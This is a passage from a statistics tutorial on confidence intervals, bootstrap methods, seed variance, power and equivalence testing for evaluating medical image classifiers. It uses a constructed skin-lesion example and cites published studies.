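The variance of macro precision has a simple formula if the class totals are left to chance, as when a researcher draws the test images at random from the whole collection. This formula, from Takahashi and colleagues, has the same form as the one for macro recall, with precisions in place of recalls and predicted totals in place of true ones. It gives a standard error of 2.01 points for the example, compared with 1.91 from a longer calculation that holds the class totals fixed. The interval around the macro precision of 77.7% is therefore ± 3.9 or ± 3.7 points, a difference that hardly matters here.

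Precision at a clinic's prevalence needs its own interval. Ying and colleagues calculate it on the logit scale, where a proportion p becomes log(p / (1 − p)), so that the limits can't fall below 0% or above 100%. The variance on that scale is

(1 − recall) / (recall × n₁) + specificity / ((1 − specificity) × n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of test images with and without the disease. The example classifier would have a precision of 14.5% for melanoma if 1% of lesions were melanomas, and the interval runs from 11.7% to 17.9%. About 85% of the variance comes from specificity, which rests on only 69 false alarms. The calculation treats the prevalence as known and assumes that the clinic's other lesions resemble those in the test set, so the real uncertainty is larger.

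### The bootstrap, step by step

The bootstrap works for nearly any score, including those without a convenient formula. It treats the test set as a stand-in for the population and draws new test sets from it:

1. Draw 2,003 images at random from the 2,003 test images, putting each one back after drawing it. Some images appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Build the confusion matrix for the drawn images from the predictions the classifier has already made, and compute the score.
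3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 scores. The values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% are the ends of the 95% interval.

This version, called the percentile bootstrap, requires no new training and takes seconds. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, considers 1,000 resamples adequate for a rough interval and recommends 10,000 or more when accuracy matters. More resamples reduce the randomness of the drawing, but they can't compensate for a small test set, because every resample draws its dermatofibromas from the same 23. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two networks on eight classes of gastrointestinal images, sensibly uses a Wilson interval for accuracy and a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples for the F1 score of each class.

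Hesterberg's general rule is to resample the way the original data were collected. Under this rule, a researcher would draw 1,341 moles from the moles, 223 melanomas from the melanomas and so on if a stratified split fixed the class totals, but would draw from all images together if the totals were left to chance. In the example, letting the totals vary only raises the standard error of macro recall from 2.05 to about 2.1 points.

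The choice matters more when a class is tiny. If resamples are drawn from all images together, the chance that one contains no dermatofibroma is about one in ten billion, but the chance that it misses a class with three images is 5%. An absent class has an undefined recall, just as a class that the classifier never predicts has an undefined precision. Leaving the absent class out of the average changes what the score measures, and counting its recall as zero adds errors that the classifier never made.

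Drawing within classes avoids this problem but biases the spread of the resampled scores downward. For a class with n images, the spread is √((n − 1)/n) times what it should be, which is 2% too small for 23 images, 18% for three and 29% for two. Hesterberg encountered the 29% shortfall in a British survey of welfare fraud that had two people in each stratum. The formula for macro recall has the same bias, because it also uses the measured recalls in place of the true ones.

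If the classifier had recognized all 23 dermatofibromas, every resample under either scheme would also show a recall of 100%, and the class would add nothing to the spread. The interval for macro recall would shrink from ± 4.0 to ± 3.0 points, although 23 images can't establish that the classifier never misses a dermatofibroma. When a small class has a recall of 100%, the interval for macro recall is probably too narrow.

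As a Bayesian remedy, Bowyer and colleagues describe a single proportion by a beta distribution with the parameters 1 + right answers and 1 + wrong answers, which always has some spread. For macro recall, the researcher can draw one value from each class's beta distribution, average the seven values and repeat this 10,000 times. In the example, the middle 95% of the averages runs from roughly 71% to 79%, slightly lower than the 72% to 80% from the formula. It is lower because the method starts by treating every recall from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which pulls the estimates for small classes towards 50%.

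### Several images of one patient

All of these calculations assume independent images. Two photographs of one lesion are not independent because a classifier that gets one wrong will probably get the other wrong too. If every patient contributes m images, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for two images of the same patient.

The usual solution is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole patients and keeps all of each patient's images together. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) uses it because images from the same patient share anatomy, pathology and imaging conditions. The resulting interval describes how much the score would vary with new patients.

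Correlation between images of the same patient can have a small effect on the confidence interval when each patient has only two. Ying and colleagues analysed 200 eyes of 100 premature infants, 49 of them with a serious retinal disease. The interval for sensitivity was 22.4 points wide when they treated the eyes as independent and 23.9 with the cluster bootstrap. However, the 22.4 comes from the exact method, which tends to give wide intervals. The normal approximation gave 20.7, so the correlation probably matters more than the difference of 1.5 points suggests. Using only one eye per infant would avoid the problem but discard half the data and give intervals more than 30 points wide.

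Treating segments of long recordings as independent can make the interval much too narrow. Takahashi and colleagues did this when they applied their formulas to a sleep study in which four classifiers labelled about 59,000 half-minute segments. The best classifier's micro F1 was 85.9%, with an interval of ± 0.3 points. But the segments came from 62 people, about 950 from each. Even if ρ were only 0.05, the correct interval would be about seven times as wide.

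Skin lesions are much closer to the first case. If the example's 2,003 images had the same ratio of images to lesions as one HAM10000 test set, they would show about 1,500 lesions. If the classifier always got all images of a lesion right or all of them wrong, the interval for macro recall would widen from ± 4.0 to at least ± 4.7 points. The true margin should lie between these two values, unless different lesions of the same patient are also strongly correlated.

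Resampling within classes is harder when images are clustered. Each lesion has one diagnosis, so the researcher can resample lesions separately for each class, but a patient with both a mole and a melanoma belongs to no single class. Ying and colleagues group patients by how many eyes they contribute and how many of those are diseased, then resample within each group. Seven classes would create too many groups, so it is simpler to resample from all patients together and let the class totals vary. None of these methods works well with very few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that standard errors corrected for clustering also gave poor coverage on small test sets.

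### How well the intervals hold up on medical images

An interval is only useful if its coverage is close to the stated 95%. In January 2026, André and colleagues published the largest test of coverage in medical imaging. For classification, they used the outputs of 19 trained models on each of 12 tasks, giving 228 combinations of model and task. The images included chest X-rays, eye photographs, endoscopy and dermoscopy.

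The true score of a real classifier is unknown, so the researchers built artificial populations with known true scores. For each combination, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's raw outputs and treated it as the population. They then drew 10,000 test sets at each of several sizes from 10 to 250 images, computed an interval from each test set and counted how many intervals contained the true score. For balanced accuracy (macro recall) and macro F1, they also went up to 5,000 images, with 3,500 test sets per size. They also recorded the average width of the intervals, because an interval from 0% to 100% would always contain the true score but be useless.

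Confidence intervals for accuracy reached a coverage of 94% with about 50 images, and those for balanced accuracy with about three times as many. Takahashi and colleagues' simulations with three classes show a similar effect of imbalance. With 100 test images, their intervals for macro F1 had a coverage of 93.8% when the classes were equal in size and 91.4% when one class had 80% of the images. With 500 images, coverage was above 94% in both cases.

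Good coverage takes far fewer images than a narrow interval. In the median scenario, it took about 1,000 images to get an interval for balanced accuracy with a width of 0.05, or ± 2.5 points. The example classifier would need about 5,200. It has more classes than any of the 12 tasks, half of which have only two, and its rarest class makes up 1% of the images. So 1,000 images is too optimistic a planning rule for collections like HAM10000.

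The percentile bootstrap was the most robust method across scores and sample sizes. The "basic" bootstrap, which mirrors the percentile interval around the measured score, was nearly always the worst. A third variant, BCa, corrects for bias and skew and is the default in SciPy, a standard Python library. It did better than the percentile method for some scores in small samples but failed badly in other settings. The percentile method's one clear weakness was macro-averaged average precision, for which its coverage improved only slowly with more images.

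For accuracy, Wilson intervals had coverage closest to 95%. With ten images, their median coverage was near 95%, against 91% for the percentile bootstrap, but the difference was meaningful only below 25 images. Bowyer and colleagues found that the bootstrap's coverage was still too low at larger sample sizes. Their simulated accuracies ranged from 0 to 1, including extreme values where the bootstrap works worst, while a median over 228 combinations barely reflects such cases. Both results support using Wilson intervals for the recall of a rare class.

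At a test size of 50, André and colleagues identified 23 combinations in which coverage for balanced accuracy was far below the rest, and 18 of them came from imbalanced sets. Thirteen of those 18 came from a single dermoscopy task with 2% melanomas, where coverage was between 8% and 50%. About 41% of random 50-image samples from that task contain no melanoma. The other five came from an endoscopy task in which one of six classes has two of the 823 images, so about 89% of random 50-image samples would miss that class.

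For accuracy, all of the failures came from imbalanced sets. Seven models on the dermoscopy task had an accuracy of 98%, which is also the score for calling every lesion benign. Their bootstrap intervals had coverage between 57% and 69%. At 98% accuracy, more than a third of samples of 50 images contain no errors, and the bootstrap interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%.

Intervals from 2,003 images may be more reliable than these failures suggest. All 23 failures for balanced accuracy occurred with very small samples and model scores of 0.66 or lower. But the reliability of an interval for macro recall depends on the number of images in the rarest classes, and 23 dermatofibromas are very few.

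The populations are also limited by the data used to build them. One task had only 53 test images, and a smooth curve fitted to a class with two or six cases may differ considerably from the real population. The main findings held when André and colleagues changed the smoothing method, but changing the method can't make up for missing cases. They assumed that images were independent and left repeated images of the same patient to a separate study, so the sample sizes they report are best read as minimums for a collection like HAM10000.

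## Repeating the training: what more runs show and how many are needed

The interval of 76.2% ± 4.0 points for the example's macro recall applies to one trained network, but researchers who propose a new method are making a claim about a training procedure. To support that claim, they need to know how much the procedure's scores vary from seed to seed.

### What changes when only the seed changes

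In repeated runs, the researcher keeps the images, the split, the network design and all settings the same, and changes only the seed. The seed determines the starting weights, the image order and any random flips or crops of the training images. Many medical classifiers start from a network already trained on everyday photographs, and then the only starting weights the seed sets are those of the last layer. Two runs with the same seed can still differ. In *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), the seed did not control the processes that alter images during training, and some graphics-card calculations were not exactly repeatable.

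Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. So the networks were almost equally good, and their scores differed mainly because the test set was limited in size.

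The explanation lies in the individual images. Let e_i be the share of runs that misclassify image i. Jordan found that a network's error on one image says almost nothing about its errors on others, beyond those average rates. The variance of the error rate over runs is then

(1/N²) × Σ e_i(1 − e_i)

where N is the number of test images. An image that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, adds nothing to the sum. The largest contributions come from images that half of the runs get wrong, such as a lesion to which the network gives nearly equal values for melanoma and mole. For CIFAR-10, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

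By the same reasoning, recall should vary more between runs for rare classes. Suppose the runs disagree about six of the example's 23 dermatofibromas, and each of the six independently has a 50% chance of being classified correctly in any run. The standard deviation of recall for that class is then √(6 × 0.25)/23, or 5.3 points. If the other classes don't vary, macro recall has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Six such images among the 1,341 moles would give mole recall a standard deviation of only 0.09 points.

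On CIFAR-10, the spread across seeds was about 65% of the standard error due to testing on only 10,000 images. If the same ratio held for the example classifier, the standard deviation between runs would be roughly 0.5 points for accuracy and 1.3 points for macro recall.

Jordan also found exceptions. After only four passes through the training images, the measured spread was 0.56 points, but the formula predicted 0.22, so those networks did differ in quality. The same happened when training was unstable and when the test images came from a different source than the training images, as they do in an external test set. Rahman and Bagci's recall for tooth decay did vary widely between seeds on X-rays from the other clinic.

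The standard deviation over runs leaves out most of the uncertainty about the test images, because every run is tested on the same images. If the 23 dermatofibromas are easy, all runs will have similar scores that are too high. Averaging runs helps only a little. With the ratio from CIFAR-10, the interval for the method's average macro recall on new patients would narrow from ± 4.0 points with one run to ± 3.3 with five, and more runs would never bring it below ± 3.1.

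### Standard deviation and standard error

Suppose the researcher trains the example method five times and gets macro recalls of 76.2%, 77.4%, 75.1%, 76.9% and 75.4%. (These values are constructed, like the matrix.) The mean is 76.2%. The standard deviation s measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean:

s = √( Σ (x_j − mean)² / (n − 1) )

where x_j is the score of run j and n is the number of runs. Here, s is 0.97 points. The standard error of the mean is s/√n, or 0.43 points. It describes how much the mean would vary if someone repeated the whole set of five runs with new seeds.

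More runs reduce the standard error but leave the standard deviation about the same, because training more networks doesn't change how much their results vary. A hospital that will install one network needs the standard deviation, because it indicates how far the result of a single training run may fall from the mean. Someone comparing two methods needs the standard error or a confidence interval for the mean.

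A 95% interval for the mean is the mean ± t × s/√n. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution and is larger than 1.96 because s is an estimate. For five runs, t is 2.776, so the interval is 76.2% ± 1.2 points. An author could report the same five runs as "76.2 ± 1.0" (standard deviation), "76.2 ± 0.4" (standard error) or "76.2 ± 1.2" (95% interval), so a table that doesn't define its ± sign is hard to interpret.

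The standard deviation also depends on whether the divisor is n or n − 1. With three runs, dividing by n − 1 gives a value 1.22 times as large (*A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, 2026). NumPy, the Python library that many researchers use for such calculations, divides by n by default.

### How large the spread is in practice

In the best-known measurement of seed effects, *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, 50 seeds gave standard deviations of about 0.1 points and ranges of about half a point. Picard considers the ImageNet figures an underestimate of the variation because all runs for a given network started from the same pretrained weights.

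Medical test sets are smaller, and the spread between runs is usually larger. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) collected results from earlier studies that trained the same model several times. The standard deviations ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 on scales from 0 to 1, with a median near 0.01, or one percentage point. Averaging the outputs of several networks (an ensemble) reduced the spread, from 0.024 to 0.005 in one lymph-node task.

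More recent papers show that some scores vary more than others between runs. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (Sourav, Miti and Mony, 2026) reports results for three networks that assign eye photographs to nine classes, each trained with three seeds and tested on 656 images. Macro F1 varied 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as accuracy for every network, which fits the argument about rare classes, but accuracy varied more than macro F1 for some of the ensembles, including the simplest. In Albzour's study of leukaemia cells, the best network's sensitivity had a standard deviation of 2.8 points over three seeds and its specificity had one of 0.7, although the test set contains more leukaemia cells than normal ones. Class size is therefore only part of the explanation, and a network's balance between recall and false alarms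 may also shift from run to run.

The spread also depends on the model. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) retrained four chest X-ray models with three additional seeds each. For two of them, the macro AUROC had a standard deviation of at most 0.001. For a third, CheXWorld, it was 0.014, and the new runs averaged 0.579, compared with 0.616 for the original run. Reporting only the original run would have overstated that model's AUROC by almost 0.04.

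For skin lesions, *CAMEO* reports a standard deviation of 1.6 points in the accuracy of a standard classifier over five seeds. The best evidence on a score averaged over the seven classes comes from *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, with 30 runs per method on the 1,512 test images of the 2018 ISIC challenge. The standard deviation of macro F2, which gives recall more influence than precision, was between 1.3 and 2.0 points. However, these runs differed in which artificial images the researchers added to the training set, and the classifier always started from the same weights. Changing only the seed could therefore produce a larger or smaller standard deviation.

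| Source | Task | Score | Runs | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picard | Everyday photographs, 10 classes | Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.23 |
| Sourav and colleagues | Eye photographs, 9 classes | Accuracy | 3 | 0.23 to 0.66 |
| Sourav and colleagues | The same | Macro F1 | 3 | 0.42 to 1.14 |
| *Cracks in Embeddings* | Chest X-rays | Macro AUROC | 3 | 0.1 or less to 1.4 |
| Albzour | Leukaemia cells | Sensitivity | 3 | 2.8 |
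| *CAMEO* | Skin lesions | Accuracy | 5 | 1.6 |
| *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* | Skin lesions, 7 classes | Macro F2 | 30 | 1.3 to 2.0 |

Other measures can vary widely between runs even when accuracy barely changes. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. The standard deviation of their accuracies was 0.06 points. The researchers then counted how many of 100 images each network provably classified the same way after any small change to the pixels. The standard deviation of that share was as high as 28.9 points. Recall for a rare class is a less extreme case, but it also needs its own standard deviation.

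Sanchez and colleagues simulated comparisons between methods trained once each, adding the seed variance of both methods to the variance from the test images. They concluded that with a spread of one point between seeds, claims based on differences of about one point are likely to be false, however large the test set. If each method has a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. An observed lead of one point then leaves a 24% chance that the other method is better on average, even with unlimited test images.

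Jordan's results suggest that this is too pessimistic for large test sets, and Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be too high in that case. The standard deviations they collected come from test sets of 16 to 188 cases, and much of that spread should disappear with more cases. For the rare classes of HAM10000, though, the relevant test set is 23 or 28 images, so their warning applies.

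### What two, three, five or ten runs establish

The next table shows how much you can learn from a given number of runs if the scores follow a bell curve. The second column gives the 95% interval for the mean in multiples of the measured standard deviation s. The third gives the likely range of the true standard deviation, also in multiples of s. The last column shows how far the best run lies above the mean on average, in true standard deviations.

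| Runs | Interval for the mean | True standard deviation | Expected lead of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 9.0 | 0.45 to 32 | 0.56 |
| 3 | ± 2.5 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | ± 1.24 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 1.16 |
| 10 | ± 0.72 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 1.54 |
| 30 | ± 0.37 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 2.04 |

If the researcher had stopped after the first three constructed runs, the mean would still have been 76.2%, but the interval would have been ± 2.9 points instead of ± 1.2.

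Three runs give an especially poor estimate of the spread. *Nanopath* (2026), a paper on models for tissue images, trained two recipes on the same three seeds. The standard deviations of their overall scores were 0.0023 and 0.0004, a fivefold difference. The second recipe may be more stable, but two equally variable recipes would give estimates at least this far apart in about 7% of cases. *Nanopath* sensibly pools the two values into 0.0017 and accepts an improvement only if it exceeds 0.004. If 0.0017 is correct, single runs of two equally good recipes would still differ by that much about 9% of the time.

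Other researchers set similar thresholds. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* accepts a difference only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation. With three runs per method, that threshold corresponds to a p-value of 0.07 (the probability of a difference at least that large if the methods were equally good). Sourav and colleagues decided in advance to count an ensemble as better than a simple vote only if its mean accuracy gain exceeded 0.45 points, the noise between seeds, and was positive for all three seeds. Neither of the two ensembles they tested met both conditions.

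Agreement between seeds is weak evidence by itself. If two methods are equally good, the new one wins with all three seeds one time in eight. A test that uses only which method wins therefore can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.25 with three seeds, as *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) notes. With five seeds the minimum is 0.0625. *CAMEO* reached this minimum for a mean gain of seven points in accuracy on images with altered backgrounds. The gain ranged from 1.8 to 13.2 points across seeds, which is more convincing than the p-value suggests.

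With three seeds, it can be better to report the difference for each seed, as *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026) does. It compares two ways of choosing training images on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes are much rarer than others. When the largest class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest, the newer method changed overall accuracy by +0.61, +0.52 and −0.27 points. Accuracy on the rare classes rose with every seed, by 2.7 points on average. The paper presents the rare-class gain as its finding and treats an overall gain as not established. It gives no p-values because a test on three pairs would have almost no chance of detecting a difference.

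### Reporting the best run

Some authors train several times and report the best result. With five runs, the best is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a method whose macro recall has a standard deviation of one point gains more than a point. In the constructed example, the author would report 77.4% instead of 76.2%. The method with more attempts benefits most, as it does when settings are chosen on the test set. On average, the best of 20 runs is about one standard deviation above the best of three.

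Researchers can make this selection unintentionally. Picard points out that researchers who adjust a method by trial and error also try a new set of random choices each time, even if the adjustment does nothing. The major computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and reviewers are more likely to accept those with the highest scores. Picard's best seed scored 0.8 points above the average, a difference that the field often treats as an advance.

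Choosing the best run on the validation set and then reporting its test score is legitimate, but Jordan's experiment suggests that this improves the test score by almost nothing when training is stable and the images come from the same source. It helps when training sometimes fails, but the paper should then report how often that happened, because other researchers who train the method with one seed will not have five runs to choose from.

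### How many runs it takes to detect a gain

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gain relative to the spread. Suppose two methods have the same standard deviation s and the researcher trains each n times with separate seeds. The difference between the two means has a standard error of s√(2/n). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To cross that line in 80% of experiments, the true difference D must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. D must therefore be 2.80 standard errors:

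D = 2.80 × s√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.80² × (s/D)² ≈ 15.7 × (s/D)²

The 80% is the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. If s is one point, detecting a true gain of half a point takes 64 runs per method, a gain of one point takes 16, and a gain of two points takes four. Allowing for s being an estimate raises the last two numbers to 17 and six.

*Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, the largest skin-lesion experiment above, reports gains in macro F2 of 1.4 to 1.6 points over the usual way of choosing artificial images. For one version of the method, the gain was 1.36 points with an interval from 0.5 to 2.3, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points across runs. By the formula, detecting a gain of that size takes about 26 runs per method, so 30 was a reasonable number. With three runs each, the interval would have been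 about ± 4 points. The 30 runs all used one network design, however, and when the researchers repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50, they found no gain over the usual choice.

The standard deviation of macro recall between runs on HAM10000 could plausibly be 1.5 points, though this has not been established. If it is, detecting a one-point gain would take about 37 runs per method and detecting a two-point gain about ten, and few papers report close to that many.

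With three runs per method, a difference must be about three standard deviations to be detected with 80% power. With five runs, it must be about two. A true gain of one standard deviation would be significant in only 16% of experiments with three runs per method and 29% with five, and those significant results would mostly overstate the gain. For example, with three runs each and a measured standard deviation of one point, the observed difference must exceed 2.3 points to be significant, which is more than twice a true gain of one point.

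*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared models other than image classifiers, at first using five seeds, and found no significant difference in one noisy setting. A simulation based on those runs estimated that five seeds gave 33% power to detect a difference from a rival whose worst-case error was 1.5 times as large, compared with 69% for ten seeds and 84% for fifteen. With fifteen seeds, the differences from all rivals were clearly significant, so the earlier result was due to using too few seeds.

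Recording each run only as a success or failure increases the number of runs needed to detect a difference. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two kinds of network that learn tasks in small simulated worlds. With this kind of record, detecting a ten-point difference in the share of runs that learned the task takes 93 seeds. Counting how many runs exceed 75% macro recall, instead of averaging the recalls, also requires more runs.

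Some researchers use the same seeds for both methods and analyse the difference for each seed. This reduces the number of runs needed if a seed that suits one method also suits the other. That seems likely if the methods share their starting weights and image order. If the two methods' scores are unrelated, pairing gains nothing and the test loses some precision. The safest plan is to measure the standard deviation of the paired differences in a pilot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests using about ten seeds for this, then doing a power calculation.

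### Three or five runs by custom

Three or five runs are customary, but no statistical argument supports those numbers. The usual justification is that more runs would take too much compute, which is often fair. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) uses three seeds per training objective in its main experiment but only one in a control experiment, because a second full set would have doubled the training. The paper acknowledges that with three seeds, one unusual model could change the outcome.

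Fewer runs are sometimes enough. A gain of ten points with a spread of one doesn't need 16 runs, and a single run can show that a method works at all. If a well-trained network's quality hardly depends on the seed, as Jordan found for CIFAR-10, money may be better spent on collecting more test cases from rare classes than on more training. *Memory or a Clock?* similarly concludes that claims extending beyond the simulated worlds it tested need more worlds rather than more seeds.

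Three runs can reveal a failed run or a very unstable method, and they are far better than one, but they can't distinguish a one-point gain in macro recall from luck at the spreads reported for skin lesions. If only a limited number of runs is possible, the researcher can use most of them for the comparison that matters most. *Medical Image Segmentation* trains its two main methods with three seeds and the others with one, labels the latter as single-seed results and does not test them for significance. A p-value from one run would reflect variation between images but not between runs.

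### Showing that two methods are equally good

Authors often report that a method that uses fewer resources performs "on par" with an established one because the difference was not significant. With two or three runs, almost no difference is significant, so this is weak evidence that the methods perform equally well. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) worked out what would be needed to support such a claim.

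Equivalence tests reverse the usual starting assumption. The researcher first fixes a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice (a later section discusses how to choose it), and then assumes that the methods differ by at least δ unless the data show otherwise. To test this, the researcher computes a 90% interval for the difference between the two means and declares the methods equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ. The level is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end.

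Their model splits the variance of a run's score into two parts. The seed variance σ² comes from differences between trained networks, and the item variance v comes from the limited number of test images. If every run had its own fresh test set, the variance of the difference between the two means would be 2(σ² + v)/n. More test images shrink v but leave σ² unchanged, and only more runs can reduce its effect. For 80% power when the methods are truly identical, the number of runs per method is

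n ≥ 2(σ² + v) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ² ≈ 17.1 × (σ² + v) / δ²

This is slightly more than the 15.7 in the formula for detecting a gain. When all runs share one test set, as they nearly always do, the researcher replaces σ² + v with s², the measured variance over runs. Adding v again would be a mistake, and for one language task with 872 test sentences it would raise the requirement from five runs to 20. When s² is used alone, the conclusion applies only to that test set.

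Knopov and Shvai applied this to an earlier comparison by Knopov of two ways of training a network to recognize pictures unlike those in its training set. Each method had two runs. The AUROCs, averaged over five test sets, were 0.702 and 0.708, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.008. The margin was 0.01, so the 90% interval for the difference had to fit between −0.01 and +0.01. It ran from −0.032 to +0.043, which is nearly four times as wide as that range.

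The experiment had almost no chance of showing equivalence. Even if the two means had been identical, the interval would have been ± 0.023 at the measured standard deviation, so the test could have succeeded only if the runs happened to be unusually close together. In a simulation with the measured variances and no true difference, two runs per method showed equivalence about 3% of the time. Reaching 80% would take 12 runs per method, compared with about five for a margin of 0.02 and 45 for a margin of 0.005. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, 12 runs per method would show equivalence only 36% of the time, and reaching 80% would take about 42.

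Knopov and Shvai stress that the figure of 12 runs is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because two runs per method barely determine the standard deviation. The data are compatible with needing anywhere from four runs to thousands.

Knopov and Shvai also checked the formula against real runs, using a public collection of 1,000 small networks that differ only in the seed. Most of the networks had similar accuracies, but the worst tenth were at least two points below the median and the worst was eight points below, so the accuracies did not follow a bell curve. The true success rate was within five percentage points of the predicted power when there were at least five runs and the predicted power was 20% or more. They therefore recommend at least five runs, even if the formula gives fewer.

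Using five pilot runs per method to calculate the number of new runs with the formula gave a success rate of 60% to 66% instead of 80%. Small pilots tend to underestimate the spread, and 60% of the time ten pilot runs included none of the worst 5% of networks. Replacing the pilot's variance with the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval raised the success rate to 78% to 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs. The same precaution makes sense when planning to detect a gain.

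Pairing by seed did not help in this kind of network. In two comparisons with ten shared seeds, a seed that worked well for one method tended to work slightly less well for the other. A new experiment would need 18 pairs for the first comparison and 14 for the second, compared with 14 and 10 separate runs per method. Ten pairs were still enough to establish equivalence within one point in both comparisons, but subsets of two or three pairs did so only 2% to 7% of the time.

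Some tasks would need an impractical number of runs. On a language task with 277 test items and unstable training, accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of six percentage points. Showing that two methods are equivalent to within one point would take 636 runs per method.

### Intervals that include both images and runs

The bootstrap in the last section resamples test images and leaves the trained network fixed. Researchers who have several runs sometimes still resample only the images, and present the result as an interval for the difference between two methods. Knopov and Shvai tested this by simulation, with two equally good methods, 2,000 test images in each of two groups, and a seed standard deviation of one point. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. More runs did not help, because each additional run narrowed the interval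 as well as improving the estimate.

The alternative is a two-level bootstrap:

1. Draw n runs with replacement from the n runs of the first method, and do the same for the second.
2. Draw one new set of test images with replacement, and score all the drawn runs on it.
3. Average the scores for each method and record the difference.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

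Using the same images for both methods keeps the comparison on the same easy and hard cases. The researcher does not need to retrain the models if they have saved every run's predictions for every image.

In the same simulation, the two-level intervals had coverage of about 84% with two runs per method and 94% to 95% with five to eight. When the seed had little effect, coverage was 98% to 100%, so the intervals were wider than necessary. When there were few runs and they agreed closely about individual images, coverage fell to 73% with two runs and 90% with five, so the intervals were too narrow. Resampling two runs, like resampling a class with two images, reproduces only half of the true variance.

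Knopov and Shvai recommend a t interval for three runs or fewer, computed from one score per run and allowing the two methods to have different variances. This interval accounts for variation between seeds but treats the test images as fixed, so it can't support a claim about new patients by itself.

The image-only bootstrap is still correct when a hospital must choose between two finished networks. The hospital needs to know which one will do better on its next patients, and resampling the images addresses that question. How other seeds would have turned out doesn't matter for this choice.

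## Repeating the split: why a single division of the data misleads

More training runs on one split can't show how much the scores depend on that split, because every run uses the same training and test images. To measure this, the researcher has to divide the images again.

### What one split leaves to chance

A stratified 80/20 split puts 23 of HAM10000's 115 dermatofibroma images in the test set. Suppose any well-trained network classifies 80 of the 115 correctly and misses the other 35. An average test set then contains 16 of those 80, which gives the example's recall of 69.6%. In about nine out of ten random splits, the test set contains between 13 and 19 of them, so recall for the class is between 57% and 83%. This variation alone gives macro recall a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. Without stratification, the number of dermatofibroma images in the test set would also vary,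 from about 15 to 31.

The split also determines what the network can learn. If most of the dermatofibromas with an unusual colour end up in the test set, few remain for training, and the network will probably misclassify the ones in the test set.

How much the choice of split matters depends on whether the claim is about a finished network or a training method. For a finished network, only the choice of test images is left to chance. A claim about a training method also has to hold for other training images. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) defines the quantity to estimate for a method as its average score on the whole population, over all possible training sets of a given size and all seeds. Any tuning counts as part of the method, provided it uses only the training portion of each split. A single split gives one draw from the distribution of these scores.

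### Which random choices matter most

The founding study of this problem in deep learning is *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021). They used five tasks: classifying the CIFAR-10 photographs, outlining objects in photographs, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system. For each source of variation in training, they repeated training 200 times, changing only that source's random choices. To vary the data, they usually drew training examples with replacement and tested on examples they had not drawn.

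Changing the data produced the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally produced less than half as much. Changing the order of the training examples, or repeating the search for settings such as the learning rate, had about the same effect as changing the starting weights. On the three classification tasks, the variance from changing the data was close to what a binomial distribution predicts for the size of the test set, so most of it came from having too few test examples. This is a greater problem for a class with 23 images than for any class in CIFAR-10.

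Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, found the same pattern in tabular data. When they trained neural networks to separate gamma rays from background noise, the AUROC spanned 1.5 points across 50 splits but only 0.6 points across 50 training seeds. In their bicycle rental data, the same splits were easy or hard for all the algorithms. Comparing methods on identical splits removes much of this shared variation.

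Runs that share a split also have correlated scores, which limits the benefit of averaging them. If each score has variance V and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean of k runs is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV

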